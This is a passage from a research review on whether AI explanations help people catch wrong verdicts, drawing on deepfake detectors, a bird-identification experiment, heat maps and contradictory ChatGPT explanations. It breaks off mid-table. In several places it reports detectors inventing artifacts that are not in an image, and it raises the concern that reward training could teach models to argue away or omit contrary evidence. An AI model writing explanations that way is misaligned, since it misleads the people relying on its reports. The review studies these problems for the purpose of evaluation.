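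People's reasons were more specific than the models', but not always better. Participants called 51 percent of the real receipts fake, citing creases, warping and uneven print. These features were often present, but thermal paper also looks like this after a week in a pocket. The models made the opposite mistake. The 14 percent figure therefore doesn't show that people had found good evidence in the other 86 percent.

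Tan and colleagues argue that the models have more information than their answers show. They combined each verdict with its confidence rating into a single score for how fake an image looked, and checked how often a fake scored higher than a real photograph. This happened 81 percent of the time for Gemini 3 Flash, 78 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 75 percent for GPT-5.1 and 61 percent for Qwen3-VL, compared with 69 percent for people.

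These scores mostly reflect the verdicts themselves. Because the models never called a real photograph fake, every fake they caught ranks above every real photograph. If confidence were uninformative for the images they called real, the four scores would be about 79, 77, 66 and 66. Only GPT-5.1 scores much higher than that, and Qwen3-VL scores lower. So GPT-5.1's confidence ratings contained some evidence about which of its "real" verdicts were wrong, while its written reasons were nearly always boilerplate. For the other three models, confidence was little help or was misleading.

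The portrait study also tested Qwen3-VL. The model scored 87 percent there, with real and fake images counted equally, and 66 percent on the dispute photographs. The tests differ in more than subject matter, since Kim and colleagues showed the models labelled examples first. Still, a gap that wide is a reason not to assume that findings about explanations of faces apply to explanations of other images.

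### People use some cues for both answers

People's reasons may be just as closely tied to their verdicts as an AI's are. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where members debate whether images, videos and recordings are real. A set of language models sorted 10,745 comments that contained both a verdict and a reason, and the verdict was "AI" in 53.1 percent of them.

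If mentioning a cue were unrelated to the commenter's verdict, the share concluding "AI" would stay near 53.1 percent for every cue. Verdicts were fairly evenly split in comments about written text and fine details (53.1 percent "AI"), lighting and geometry (53.4 percent), and consistency between frames or images (48.3 percent). They leaned towards "AI" in comments about anatomy (66.3 percent), visual artifacts such as blurring and warping (65.9 percent), and audio (74.3 percent).

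The even splits don't establish Elmas's claim that people rely too much on cues that don't discriminate between real and fake. One commenter may correctly call a picture AI-made because the writing on a sign is garbled, and another may correctly call a different picture real because the sign is legible. We should expect an even split from people who look at the sign and report what they find. To learn whether the cue helps, we would need to know how often the commenters who used it were correct.

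The comparison with Kim and colleagues also depends on how each study names its cues. Lighting can look right or wrong, so a cue called "lighting" can support either verdict, whereas "over-smooth" already describes a fault and naturally goes with "AI". The forum study put complaints about smooth skin under visual artifacts, and about a third of the comments in that category did not conclude "AI". In the portrait study, at most about 5 percent of the remarks about over-smoothness came with a "real" verdict. People may be more willing than models to notice a fault and still call an image real, but some of the forum commenters were probably blaming photo editing or compression.

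Only 2.5 percent of comments openly argued both ways. This is partly because Elmas selected comments that had a verdict followed by a word such as "because", which favours people who give reasons for one answer. Even so, people evidently write one-sided explanations too.

### When the explanation comes second

In some detectors, the explanation agrees with the verdict by design. *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry in which one part of the system decides whether an image is real or fake, and a language model then writes an explanation for that answer. The language model takes no part in the decision and doesn't compare the alternatives, so its explanation would contain a cue against the verdict only by accident. The system was right on 93.5 percent of the test images, which means about one image in fifteen got an explanation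 written to support the wrong answer.

Even when a single model gives both the verdict and the explanation, it may be accurate but give poor reasons, and its reasons can improve without its verdicts improving. *Omni-Fake* (2026) introduces a benchmark for detecting fake images, audio and video, and a detector, Omni-Fake-R1, trained with rewards for good explanations as well as for correct answers. Removing the rewards for explanations made the explanations considerably worse by an automatic measure but left detection almost unchanged.

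This separation also allows a detector to describe things that aren't there. Chen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Judge*, explain that a model may list artifacts typical of fakes without having found them in the image. Their remedy has the model gather evidence from particular regions before it judges. Across five models with public weights, this reduced the rate of invented details by up to 21.3 percent and raised detection accuracy by up to 12.8 percent. *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* (2026) likewise criticises several earlier detectors for reasoning that isn't grounded in the image. *TriDF* (2025), a collection of test cases for such detectors, scores invented details separately from detection and from the ability to recognise real artifacts.

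When an AI's verdict is wrong, an invented artifact in its explanation is worse for the reader than a stock phrase, because a stock phrase gives them no reason to change their mind. If the AI describes a nonexistent blur at the hairline, someone who correctly thought a photograph was real could decide it is fake, unless they check the hairline.

*Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026) found no hallucinations in AI explanations, but it defined a hallucination as a correct verdict supported by an artifact that was missing or wrong. An invented detail that accompanied a wrong verdict would not have counted. Six models explained their verdicts on ten portraits, five times each, and one researcher compared the explanations with the images. The researchers also report that every wrong verdict came with coherent reasoning, but with only one person checking ten images, this is weak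 evidence that the cited features were really there.

Four of the six models labeled one AI-made portrait as real in all five runs. The other two identified it as AI-made, and their explanations cited inconsistent blurring in the hair and an implausible background. These flaws were visible, but the explanations that came with the wrong verdicts didn't mention them. A second detector's explanation may be a better place to look for such evidence.

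### Where heat maps point

Some explanations use no words. A heat map, for example, colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a detector's output. It can highlight skin without describing it as too smooth or reassuringly rough, so it can't give the wrong description. If it highlights the right area, people can examine that area themselves.

*AI-Generated Images* (Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heat maps point to places where people see evidence. The researchers showed 52 fake images to 100 people, who marked one or two spots that looked artificial and wrote down why. They turned the marks into maps and compared these with heat maps from 16 methods applied to four detectors. Their similarity score is 0 when two maps don't overlap and 1 when they have the same pattern.

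When marks were grouped by the reason people gave, the best combination of method and detector scored 0.38 for texture and details, 0.38 for odd shapes and anatomy, 0.22 for nonsense writing, and 0.18 for strange backgrounds. The low score for writing is disappointing because garbled writing is among the easiest signs for a person to check. Agreement was highest in pictures without people, which is a problem for anyone using heat maps on portraits.

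Poletti and colleagues think that detectors combine many low-level features rather than isolating the things people would name. That is plausible, but the scores may exaggerate the gap. Each kind of reason accounts for only some of the marks, so its map is patchier and harder to match. When the researchers pooled all the reasons about visual quality, the best score rose to 0.47. They give no score for a randomly placed heat map, so it is hard to say how poor 0.22 is. Because the scores average over images without separating the fakes that a detector missed, they don't show where heat maps point when the verdict is wrong.

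### Finding the evidence and explaining it away

Longer explanations seem more likely to contain useful evidence when the verdict is wrong. In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to judge 500 photographs and 500 AI-made images and explain their answers in detail. Most answers were at least a paragraph long. They report that models often identified a genuine anomaly but then dismissed it because the rest of the picture looked fine.

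In one fake street scene, a no-parking sign reads "PARKING SKNE OEAROKY". The model called the image real. It noted that the text was gibberish and might arouse suspicion, but suggested that someone had altered the sign after the photograph was taken. The explanation is partly correct because it points out the gibberish, which a reader can check in a second.

Yang and colleagues say that one such mistake is enough to prove an image fake. They are probably right about a sign like this, but the rule is too strong in general. The people who rejected real receipts because of their creases followed much the same rule.

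Yang and colleagues say these cases occur "frequently" but give no count, so how common they are is unknown. Their examples may still be compatible with the low numbers for portraits. A model writing several paragraphs can mention the sign and then argue against it, while a model limited to one sentence will usually state only what supports its answer. The models and images also differ. For example, a street scene can contain writing, but a cropped face usually can't. Asking the same models for short and long explanations of the same images would show how much length matters.

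The way developers reward explanations could make such cases rarer. Yang and colleagues had people compare pairs of explanations to create a test for AI judges that score explanations during training. In their guidelines, they asked people to consider whether an explanation mentions all the important distortions, which would favour explanations that mention the sign. They also asked whether it contradicts itself and whether it "shut down any opposing points". A model trained to meet those last two criteria might learn to dismiss the sign more persuasively, or to leave it out.

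The comparisons also show that a model can be less accurate even when people prefer its explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 94 percent of its comparisons but judged only 79 percent of the images correctly, while GPT-4o won 33 percent and judged 92 percent correctly. But the annotators rated how well each model argued and didn't use the explanations to decide whether an image was fake. None of the other analyses tested that either, so we can't tell from them whether someone shown the street scene would be persuaded by the gibberish on the sign or by the model's excuse for it.

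## Experiments that vary the verdict and the explanation separately

Someone who sees gibberish on a street sign beside the verdict "real" may use the sign or simply follow the verdict. An experiment can tell these apart by pairing both right and wrong verdicts with explanations that support them and explanations that don't. Baer and colleagues found only three earlier experiments that had directly manipulated whether an explanation was correct. One of them, the bird identification study by Morrison and colleagues, is the closest to this report's question because some of its explanations pointed to the true answer when the verdict was wrong.

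### Twelve birds

The 136 participants came from birding and conservation groups and from a website that recruits people for research. They first took a test with pictures of six birds, three easy and three hard. A clustering algorithm divided them by score into 83 experts, who averaged 84 percent, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39 percent, so the "experts" were not necessarily professionals.

Each participant then identified 12 birds from photographs in a two-stage design, without learning whether their answers were right.

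About half the participants got a text explanation, a single generated line describing features such as a yellow belly, black stripes on the breast and a grey head. The others got the three photographs from the AI's training set that the AI measured as most similar to the bird. These photographs had no species labels.

Here again, an explanation is "correct" if it fits the species the AI named, even if the AI named the wrong species. Pictures counted as correct when all three showed the named species, and as incorrect when at least two showed something else. Text counted as incorrect if it had at least one false detail. One description, for example, gave the Cerulean Warbler a grey head, which it doesn't have.

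Every participant judged three birds in each of four combinations. With pictures, the combinations looked like this:

| | Pictures fit the verdict | Pictures don't fit the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | A Magnolia Warbler, named correctly, with three Magnolia Warblers | A Nashville Warbler, named correctly, with a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart |
| Wrong verdict | A bird given the wrong name, with three pictures of the wrongly named species | A Tennessee Warbler, named as an Orange-crowned Warbler, with three Tennessee Warblers |

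The AI had correctly named 1,609 (86 percent) of the 1,864 images from which the researchers chose, but it was wrong about half the birds that participants saw.

### Experts gave in when the pictures matched the wrong name

The largest effect appeared among experts who saw pictures. When they had named the bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong name, they kept their answer 57 percent of the time if the pictures didn't fit the wrong name (an "incorrect" explanation), but only 29 percent of the time if the pictures did fit it (a "correct" one). These rates are their RSR.

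The difference is large but comes from a modest number of answers. The 42 experts who saw pictures together received 126 wrong verdicts with each kind of explanation. Before seeing the AI's output, they named 46 percent of all their birds correctly. If they did equally well on the birds the AI got wrong, each RSR figure is based on about 58 cases.

One sentence in the paper's results section has the effect backwards, almost certainly by mistake. It says that people overrode wrong verdicts more often when the explanation was correct, but the regression coefficient it describes is −1.40, which means they did so less often. The RSR figures and the later discussion are both consistent with the coefficient.

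Mismatched pictures also made people reject correct verdicts more often. When experts' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 16 percentage points less often with mismatched pictures than with matching ones, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). For non-experts the gap was 26 points and more reliable (p = 0.01). Someone might understandably reject a correct "Nashville Warbler" when the supporting pictures show three quite different birds.

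Morrison and colleagues combine these effects in a measure they call deception of reliance. It takes RAIR and RSR with correct explanations, subtracts the same figures with incorrect ones, and treats the two differences as the sides of a right triangle:

> deception = √[(difference in RAIR)² + (difference in RSR)²]

For experts shown pictures, the differences are 0.16 and −0.28, which gives 0.32. Squaring removes the signs, so the measure combines a harm of mismatched pictures (people reject right verdicts) with a benefit (people resist wrong ones). It reflects how strongly the pictures affected people but not whether the pictures helped them, so RAIR and RSR are more informative when kept separate.

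### Evidence about the bird or a sign of trouble?

Mismatched pictures may have helped experts resist the wrong name because the experts recognised the birds in them. An expert who had answered "Tennessee Warbler" would see three Tennessee Warblers beside the AI's "Orange-crowned Warbler" and have good reason to keep that answer. If so, the experts were using evidence from the explanation of a wrong verdict.

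But the expert may have noticed only that the three pictures showed different species, which makes an AI look confused whatever the species are. Someone can reject a verdict for that reason without knowing what the bird is. One participant wrote that confident wording suits cases in which all the reference pictures match.

The paper is unclear about how often the pictures showed the true species. In a footnote, Morrison and colleagues write that the pictures did not match the bird in 40 percent of the cases with a wrong verdict and an incorrect explanation. In the discussion, they instead give 40 percent as the share of cases in which the three pictures showed different species from one another. The corresponding figure for right verdicts is 90 percent in both places.

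The second reading fits the definitions better. When the verdict was right, an incorrect set had at least two pictures of some other species, so on the footnote's reading the figure should be 100 percent, not 90. On either reading, about six of the ten wrong-verdict birds with mismatched pictures probably came with evidence for the true answer. On the footnote's reading, those six sets matched the bird. On the second reading, each of the six showed a single species other than the one the AI had named, most likely the true one.

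Comparing experts' answers on these six birds with their answers on the other four would help show why they resisted the wrong name. If they resisted it much more often on the six, they were probably using the pictures as evidence. If they resisted it about equally often in both groups, or more often with the mixed pictures, they were probably reacting to the mismatch itself. With so few birds, the comparison would be rough but more informative than the pooled figure of 57 percent.

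The gap between 57 and 29 percent may also partly reflect differences between the birds. The experiment varied the verdict and the explanation separately, but the AI produced only one set of similar pictures for each photograph, so the matching and mismatched groups contain different birds. When all three of the most similar pictures show the wrongly named species, the bird probably looks a lot like that species, and an expert might have accepted the wrong name without seeing any pictures. Nobody in the study saw a verdict alone, so we can't tell how often experts would have done so.

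None of this tested recovery, which RSR doesn't count. Morrison and colleagues don't report how often an expert who first said, for instance, "Nashville Warbler" switched to "Tennessee Warbler" after seeing the pictures. The pictures had no species names under them, which made such recoveries harder. With names, even a beginner could have read off the true species and considered it.

### A warning that carried no information

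In practice, a mismatch between the verdict and the pictures could help even someone who can't identify the birds spot a wrong verdict. It couldn't in this experiment, because the researchers attached mismatched pictures to exactly half of the right verdicts and half of the wrong ones. A mismatch was therefore equally likely whether the verdict was right or wrong (a likelihood ratio of 1). Anyone who became more suspicious of the AI after every mismatch would reject more verdicts, both right and wrong, and this is roughly what happened.

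Outside the experiment, mismatches are probably more common when the AI is wrong. Suppose, using invented percentages, that they occurred with 50 percent of its 255 wrong verdicts and 5 percent of its 1,609 right ones. That would be about 128 mismatches with wrong verdicts and 80 with right ones, so a mismatch would raise the chance of an error from 14 percent to 61 percent. The participants' suspicion could therefore have been a sensible habit that worked against them in the balanced design.

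It would mainly help experts, though. An expert who rejects a wrong name often knows the right one, but a non-expert usually doesn't. With matching pictures, non-experts ended up identifying 49 percent of their birds correctly, close to the 50 percent they would have scored by copying the AI every time. With mismatched pictures, they scored 37 percent.

### Non-experts and text

Non-experts' RSR was about the same with matching and mismatched pictures, but this result means little because it rests on very few cases. Before seeing the AI's output, non-experts in the picture group named only about 25 of 300 birds correctly, and those in the text group about 21 of 336. RSR counts only the correctly named birds that the AI got wrong, and splitting these by kind of explanation leaves perhaps half a dozen cases in each group. In the regression for text, the comparison of experts with non-experts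 has a coefficient of 15.9 and a standard error of 592, a typical sign that one group has almost no cases of the outcome.

The text descriptions gave no clear result for experts either. Their RSR was 9 points higher with correct descriptions than with incorrect ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Morrison and colleagues warn against comparing text and pictures directly because they provide different information. The descriptions were also so brief that many of them fitted several species, so even an expert would struggle to catch an error in one like "brown wings and a yellow beak".

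The researchers also varied how confident the explanations sounded, using words such as "definitely" in some and "might be" in others. This had no detectable effect on RSR or RAIR, even though many participants said they wanted the wording to reflect how sure the AI was.

Some of the "incorrect" explanations may have contained useful cues, since a detail that doesn't fit the wrongly predicted species can fit the true one. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that sorting explanations into correct and incorrect hides such cases. They suggest studying explanations in which some details fit the true species and others fit the predicted one. Such explanations would count as partly correct in this report, but the study had no separate condition for them.

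Experts' final answers were right for 57 percent of the birds with text explanations and 55 percent with pictures, better than both their own first answers and the AI's 50 percent. The paper presents this as people and AI doing better together than either does alone. But the AI scored 50 percent only because the researchers chose its errors. At its usual 86 percent it would have beaten the experts, so the result doesn't show that experts would improve on the AI's answers in ordinary use.

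### Thinking in words and thinking in pictures

The same 136 people also answered a questionnaire about whether they tend to think in words or in images, and Spitzer and colleagues used these answers in their 2025 reanalysis. They again found that people kept right answers less often when the explanation fitted a wrong verdict, but this isn't independent support because the data were the same.

People with a more visual thinking style were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, but less likely to keep their own right answer when the AI was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that visual thinkers may judge the AI's advice better because the task is visual. That could explain why they switched to right answers more often, but not why they gave up their own right answers more often. A simpler explanation for both results is that visual thinkers in this sample followed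 the AI more.

Verbal thinkers kept their right answers more often with text, and other people did so more often with pictures, but the evidence for this pattern is weak (p = 0.081). A similar pattern in final accuracy just passed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.044). Because the paper tests 18 hypotheses, though, we would expect about one to pass by chance even if none were true.

People who understand text easily may also be hurt more by its mistakes. Verbal thinkers got 63.5 percent of their birds right when text explanations were correct and 51.0 percent when they were incorrect, a drop of 12.5 points, compared with about 6 for visual thinkers. Perhaps verbal thinkers paid more attention to the text. That attention might help them when an explanation contains an accurate cue against a wrong verdict, but this analysis doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

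The percentages are consistent with as few as 16 verbal thinkers in the text group. The paper also gives an overall average of 63.5 percent, which can't be higher than both the 60.7 percent it gives for the experts among the verbal thinkers and the 50 percent it gives for the non-experts. It would be premature to design separate explanations for verbal and visual users based on these figures.

### What people remember after the AI is gone

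In *Don't be Fooled* (2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues asked people to classify architectural styles with the help of an AI's text explanations. According to Baer and colleagues' summary of the results, incorrect explanations reduced people's accuracy while they worked with the AI and left them less able to do the task alone afterwards.

The damage that remains when people later work alone probably comes from what the explanations taught them, since they no longer have a verdict to copy. For example, someone who read in an explanation that pointed arches are a mark of Baroque buildings may apply that rule to the next church and misjudge it, because pointed arches are typical of Gothic buildings.

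The strength of this evidence depends on the comparison group. People who see correct explanations may learn something useful from them, in which case people who see incorrect explanations will do worse by comparison even if they have learned nothing false. If people who saw incorrect explanations did worse than people who saw none, that would be better evidence that they had learned bad rules.

If people do learn cues this way, the content of an explanation matters even when the verdict is right. A reader whose detector correctly labels a portrait fake but cites a harmless shadow as evidence avoids one mistake, but may misjudge other portraits later. A sound cue given with a wrong verdict could mislead the reader about that portrait but help with later ones. This benefit seems harder to achieve, because the reader would have to find out that the verdict was wrong before learning to trust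 the cue.

### When a highlight points slightly to one side

The studies of birds and buildings classed explanations as either correct or incorrect, though many real explanations are only partly correct. A March 2026 line-graph experiment by Baer and colleagues tested four degrees of correctness in a task where participants couldn't rely on knowledge of birds or faces.

Each graph was a jagged line of 200 points that contained a peak or a valley 30 points wide, among random bumps of about the same size. The simulated classifier output "Class A" for a peak and "Class B" for a valley. A coloured highlight showed participants where to look, but not whether to expect a peak or a valley, so they still had to read the graph. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the classifier's output for 20 more without feedback.

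The researchers made the highlight less correct by sliding it to one side, so that it covered only part of the peak or valley, along with an irrelevant part of the line next to it. Each participant saw highlights with only one level of correctness. A participant who guessed would be right half the time.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Average accuracy | Gain over guessing | People who described the right pattern |
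|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 19.0 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 12.5 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4.4 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2.5 points | 2 of 48 |

A highlight that was 70 percent right had less than a quarter of the value of a fully correct one. The difference between 100 and 85 percent was too uncertain to interpret, but value clearly dropped between 85 and 70 percent, and little remained below that.

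People's scores varied widely, which the averages don't show. With perfect highlights, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80 percent of the answers correctly, while many others were close to guessing. When highlight quality was 70 or 55 percent, nobody scored above 75 percent. Poor highlights seem to have stopped people from working out the rule at all, rather than making everyone a little worse.

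A displaced highlight could do this by suggesting the wrong rule. When it covers little more than half of a peak, a viewer sees mostly a rise or mostly a fall, depending on which way the highlight was moved. The viewer might then conclude that the classifier relies on trends, and many participants did name features such as trends. But the researchers moved the highlight left or right at random, so the trend inside it would do little to help predict the answer.

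People didn't always notice that they had failed to understand. With perfect highlights, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 percent, 40 percent still agreed, and at 55 percent, 37 percent did, although both groups predicted barely better than chance. Conversely, of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect highlights, nine described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used, and two reported no pattern. This is a reason to be careful with experiments that only ask people which cues they used.

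The result suggests that an explanation that points near the right place may be nearly useless to someone who doesn't know what to look for. But in a portrait, a partly correct heat map that covers the jaw and half a cheek may still work, because people know what a cheek is and can look at the rest of it. Baer and colleagues deliberately removed this kind of knowledge from their experiment. Every participant also saw a highlight, so the experiment can't show whether the worst highlights misled people or just didn't help.

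The simulated classifier was also never wrong, so an explanation that was right about the classifier was always right about the graph too. When a verdict is wrong, an explanation can be right about one but not the other. Baer and colleagues propose a future study that varies these two kinds of accuracy separately, to see whether an explanation that matches the task instead of the AI helps people or hurts them.

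### Similar pictures can make a wrong label convincing

The bird experts accepted the wrong name most often when the pictures supported it. In an example from *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), two image classifiers labelled a photograph of a tow truck as a cab, and users had to accept or reject the label. Everyone who saw the label without a visual explanation rejected it, but three of the six people who also saw an explanation based on similar images accepted it.

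The groups are tiny. The text gives six users without an explanation, but the panels list three for each comparison, and these may be the same three people. If the explanations had no effect and three people in all happened to accept the label, all three would be in the group with explanations 24 percent of the time if the other group had three people, and 9 percent of the time if it had six. The researchers also picked this photograph because explanations seemed to have fooled people, and the paper's overall finding is that such explanations improve accuracy. The tow truck example shows what the effect might look like, but it is hardly evidence of how often it occurs.

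The same appendix describes a case where people accepted a supposedly wrong label because the benchmark was poorly labelled. Some apparent over-reliance in image experiments may therefore be people correctly disagreeing with the benchmark.

Other studies of similar examples have had mixed results. Casolin and colleagues cite a clinical study in which people's acceptance of recommendations did not differ significantly between example-based and feature-based explanations. They also cite an image classification study by Humer and colleagues in which examples helped people only when the AI was wrong, by making its errors easier to spot. Morrison and colleagues describe a drawing game in which examples helped players understand the AI's wrong guesses, and an experiment in which examples improved people's performance with AI while feature-based explanations led to over-reliance.

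Some of this disagreement may come from how the systems choose their examples. If a system shows only pictures of the species it has named, the pictures will always support its verdict, even when the verdict is wrong. The system in the bird study instead chose the most similar pictures, whatever their species, so Tennessee Warblers could appear beside the name "Orange-crowned Warbler". An experiment could test this by showing two groups of people the same wrongly named bird, with pictures chosen by a different rule for each group and the species names printed underneath. Keeping the bird and the wrong verdict the same for both groups would also remove the main weakness of the bird study.

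## Experiments on explanations that contain contradictions or errors

Bird experts resisted the AI's wrong names more often when the example pictures didn't fit the name, but it was hard to tell what they were reacting to. It is also hard to tell what people are reacting to when a written explanation contradicts itself or the verdict.

A reader who notices a contradiction can treat it as a warning about the whole output and disregard both the verdict and the reasons. Alternatively, the reader can treat the conflicting cue as evidence for the other answer and weigh it against the verdict. If a detector returns "Real, but the skin is unusually smooth", the reader might stop relying on the detector, or might check the cheeks to see whether the skin looks too smooth to be real.

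### The texture remark as a warning and as evidence

In the less informative version of the earlier worked example, the detector labeled 240 portraits "real" while its explanations mentioned suspicious skin texture. Sixty of these portraits were fakes and 180 were real photographs. Suppose a person who is right 70 percent of the time without help judges all 240.

| What the person does after the remark | Right answers out of 240 |
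|---|---|
| Follows the verdict anyway | 180 |
| Takes it as a warning and judges the portrait without the detector | 168 |
| Takes it as a warning and gives the opposite answer | 60 |
| Takes it as evidence, checks the cheeks and answers "fake" if they are over-smooth | 189 |

Readers who heed the warning get fewer answers right here because the detector makes the remark mostly about real photographs. In the more informative version, it makes the remark about 60 fakes and 45 real photographs. For these 105 images, following the verdict gives 45 right answers, reversing it gives 60, and judging without the detector gives about 74. A reader can therefore benefit from the warning without considering what the remark is about.

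In an experiment, either response could lead a participant to answer "fake". A contradiction that favours neither answer could serve as a control, like the earlier remark about the crooked collar. For example, the light might be described as falling on the left of the face in one sentence and on the right in the next.

### Thinking aloud with ChatGPT

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first observed how people dealt with contradictions as they came up. In June 2024, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. They could send unlimited messages and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the internet themselves.

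ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people's final answers agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people still agreed with it in 9. It gave no answer in the remaining case. When asked to go through the questions again and challenge ChatGPT's replies, people still gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases.

Some replies contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT answered that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo, but added that each city had hosted twice. This was before the 2024 Games, so the second statement was correct and was enough to answer the question. Other contradictions appeared only across several replies. One participant who noticed that ChatGPT was inconsistent on simple questions said this made them trust it less, and submitted a different answer from ChatGPT's.

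Another participant wanted to know whether Tesla had shown its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. Dropbox was founded in 2007, so the two dates give opposite answers, and neither was much use as evidence until the participant knew which was right. The contradiction prompted the participant to check individual facts over three more rounds, and they got the answer right.

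### Three contradictions in twelve wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment with 308 people. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

With each question, participants saw a prepared response from a fictional system called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Half of its responses included an explanation, and half included links to sources. The table shows how often people's answers agreed with Theta's.

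| What came with Theta's answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised people's agreement with Theta's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong and whether or not they came with sources. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more than with right ones because the right answers were surprising.

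The researchers called an explanation inconsistent if it contained statements that can't all be true at the same time. They didn't write any contradictions on purpose, but went through every pair of statements in the explanations that ChatGPT had produced. They found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers:

- Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million and 430 million, which makes Brazil's share just under half.
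- It claimed that skin has a higher percentage of water than lungs, but gave the figures as 64 percent for skin and 83 percent for lungs.
- It claimed that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but also named echidnas as egg-layers.

People agreed with the wrong answer 83.3 percent of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 percent of the time when it was inconsistent (p = 0.002). Inconsistency therefore reduced agreement with the wrong answer by about one-sixth.

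Still, about 70 percent went along with a wrong answer even though its explanation contained facts that contradicted it. They also rated the contradictory explanations 5.13 out of 7 for how well they justified the answer, not far below the 5.59 for consistent ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions, but didn't ask whether they had. Some people may have skimmed past the numbers, and others may have accepted an excuse, such as the vague suggestion in the explanation about skin and lungs that the 83 percent was relative to the make-up of lung tissue.

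The benefit also looks smaller when compared with giving no explanation. Without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers about 73 percent of the time, compared with 69.7 percent when the explanation contained contradictions, a difference well within the range of chance. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the harm done by explaining a wrong answer, but they didn't clearly make people more accurate than no explanation would have.

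Even the comparison with consistent explanations has a weakness, because the contradictory explanations came from three questions and the consistent ones from the other nine. People may have found Theta's answers to those three questions less believable regardless of the explanations. The same data could test this, because some participants saw those three wrong answers with no explanation.

### A warning and evidence with the same result

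All three contradictions contained the facts needed for the right answer. Nineteen people gave contradictions as a reason for disagreeing with Theta. One used the population figures as evidence, explaining that they put Brazil's share closer to 50 percent than to two thirds. Others wrote only that they disagreed when Theta contradicted itself, so they seem to have treated the contradiction more as a warning.

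The counts of right and wrong answers can't distinguish these responses, because each question had only two possible answers. Someone who rejected Theta's "yes" about Brazil as untrustworthy would answer "no", just like someone who did the division. For this reason, and because people answered only once, after seeing Theta's response, the experiment can't identify recoveries.

Questions with more possible answers would be better for this purpose. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used material from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, whose questions normally offer five answers. People who saw only a wrong AI prediction answered correctly 27.5 percent of the time. Explanations by experts raised this to 36.2 percent. Accuracy was highest with explanations from a language model, but still below 50 percent.

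The paper calls this "recovery", but its accuracy figures count every right answer given despite a wrong prediction, including those from people who would have been right anyway. Distrust alone would still be a poor way to raise these figures, because people who reject the AI's answer have four other options to choose from. The study didn't vary the contradictions in the explanations, so the explanations may have helped in another way, such as by clarifying the question.

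### What happens to right answers

Contradictions that help people reject wrong answers may not be useful overall if they also make people reject right ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues couldn't test for this, because they found no contradictions in their 12 explanations for right answers.

One explanation comes close to contradicting itself. Theta answered that our eyes have more than a million moving parts, which is correct according to the researchers' key, but its explanation included the caveat that each component may not be a moving part as such. A stricter reader might call that a contradiction. Finding no contradictions in 12 explanations is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 22 percent.

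The contradictions may also be more common in this set of wrong answers than in everyday use. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. A model that has the right population figures can easily include them when it is asked to defend the wrong conclusion, and the explanation then contradicts itself. When a model makes its own mistake, it may also get the figures wrong, which would make the explanation consistent. The researchers report that asking ChatGPT the questions directly gave similar responses, but they didn't count the contradictions in those.

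A later experiment added responses that were right but inconsistent. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 604 people answered eight of these questions with responses that were right or wrong and consistent or inconsistent, in equal numbers. Its main purpose was to test how introductory videos about language models affect reliance. One right but inconsistent response stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and later that diving in the area is completely banned. The correct answer is "yes", so a reader who takes the second statement as evidence gets the question wrong. A reader who takes the contradiction as a warning may also get it wrong, because rejecting the response's "yes" leaves only "no".

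### Faulty reasoning about right and wrong

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured whether people notice errors and what happens to their agreement with right verdicts. Each of the 800 participants saw one everyday scene, with a picture, a short description, an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. A verdict counted as right if it matched the judgment of most people who had labelled the scene, so "right" is less firm here than for questions about Brazil.

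The researchers started with chains of reasoning that contained no deliberate errors, for both right and wrong verdicts. They then altered one important sentence in some of the chains. They deleted the sentence to create an omission, reversed its claim to contradict other steps, or added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description, which they call a hallucination.

Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

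| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No deliberate error | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Right | Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 |
| Right | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Right | Invented detail | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 |
| Wrong | No deliberate error | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Wrong | Omission | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
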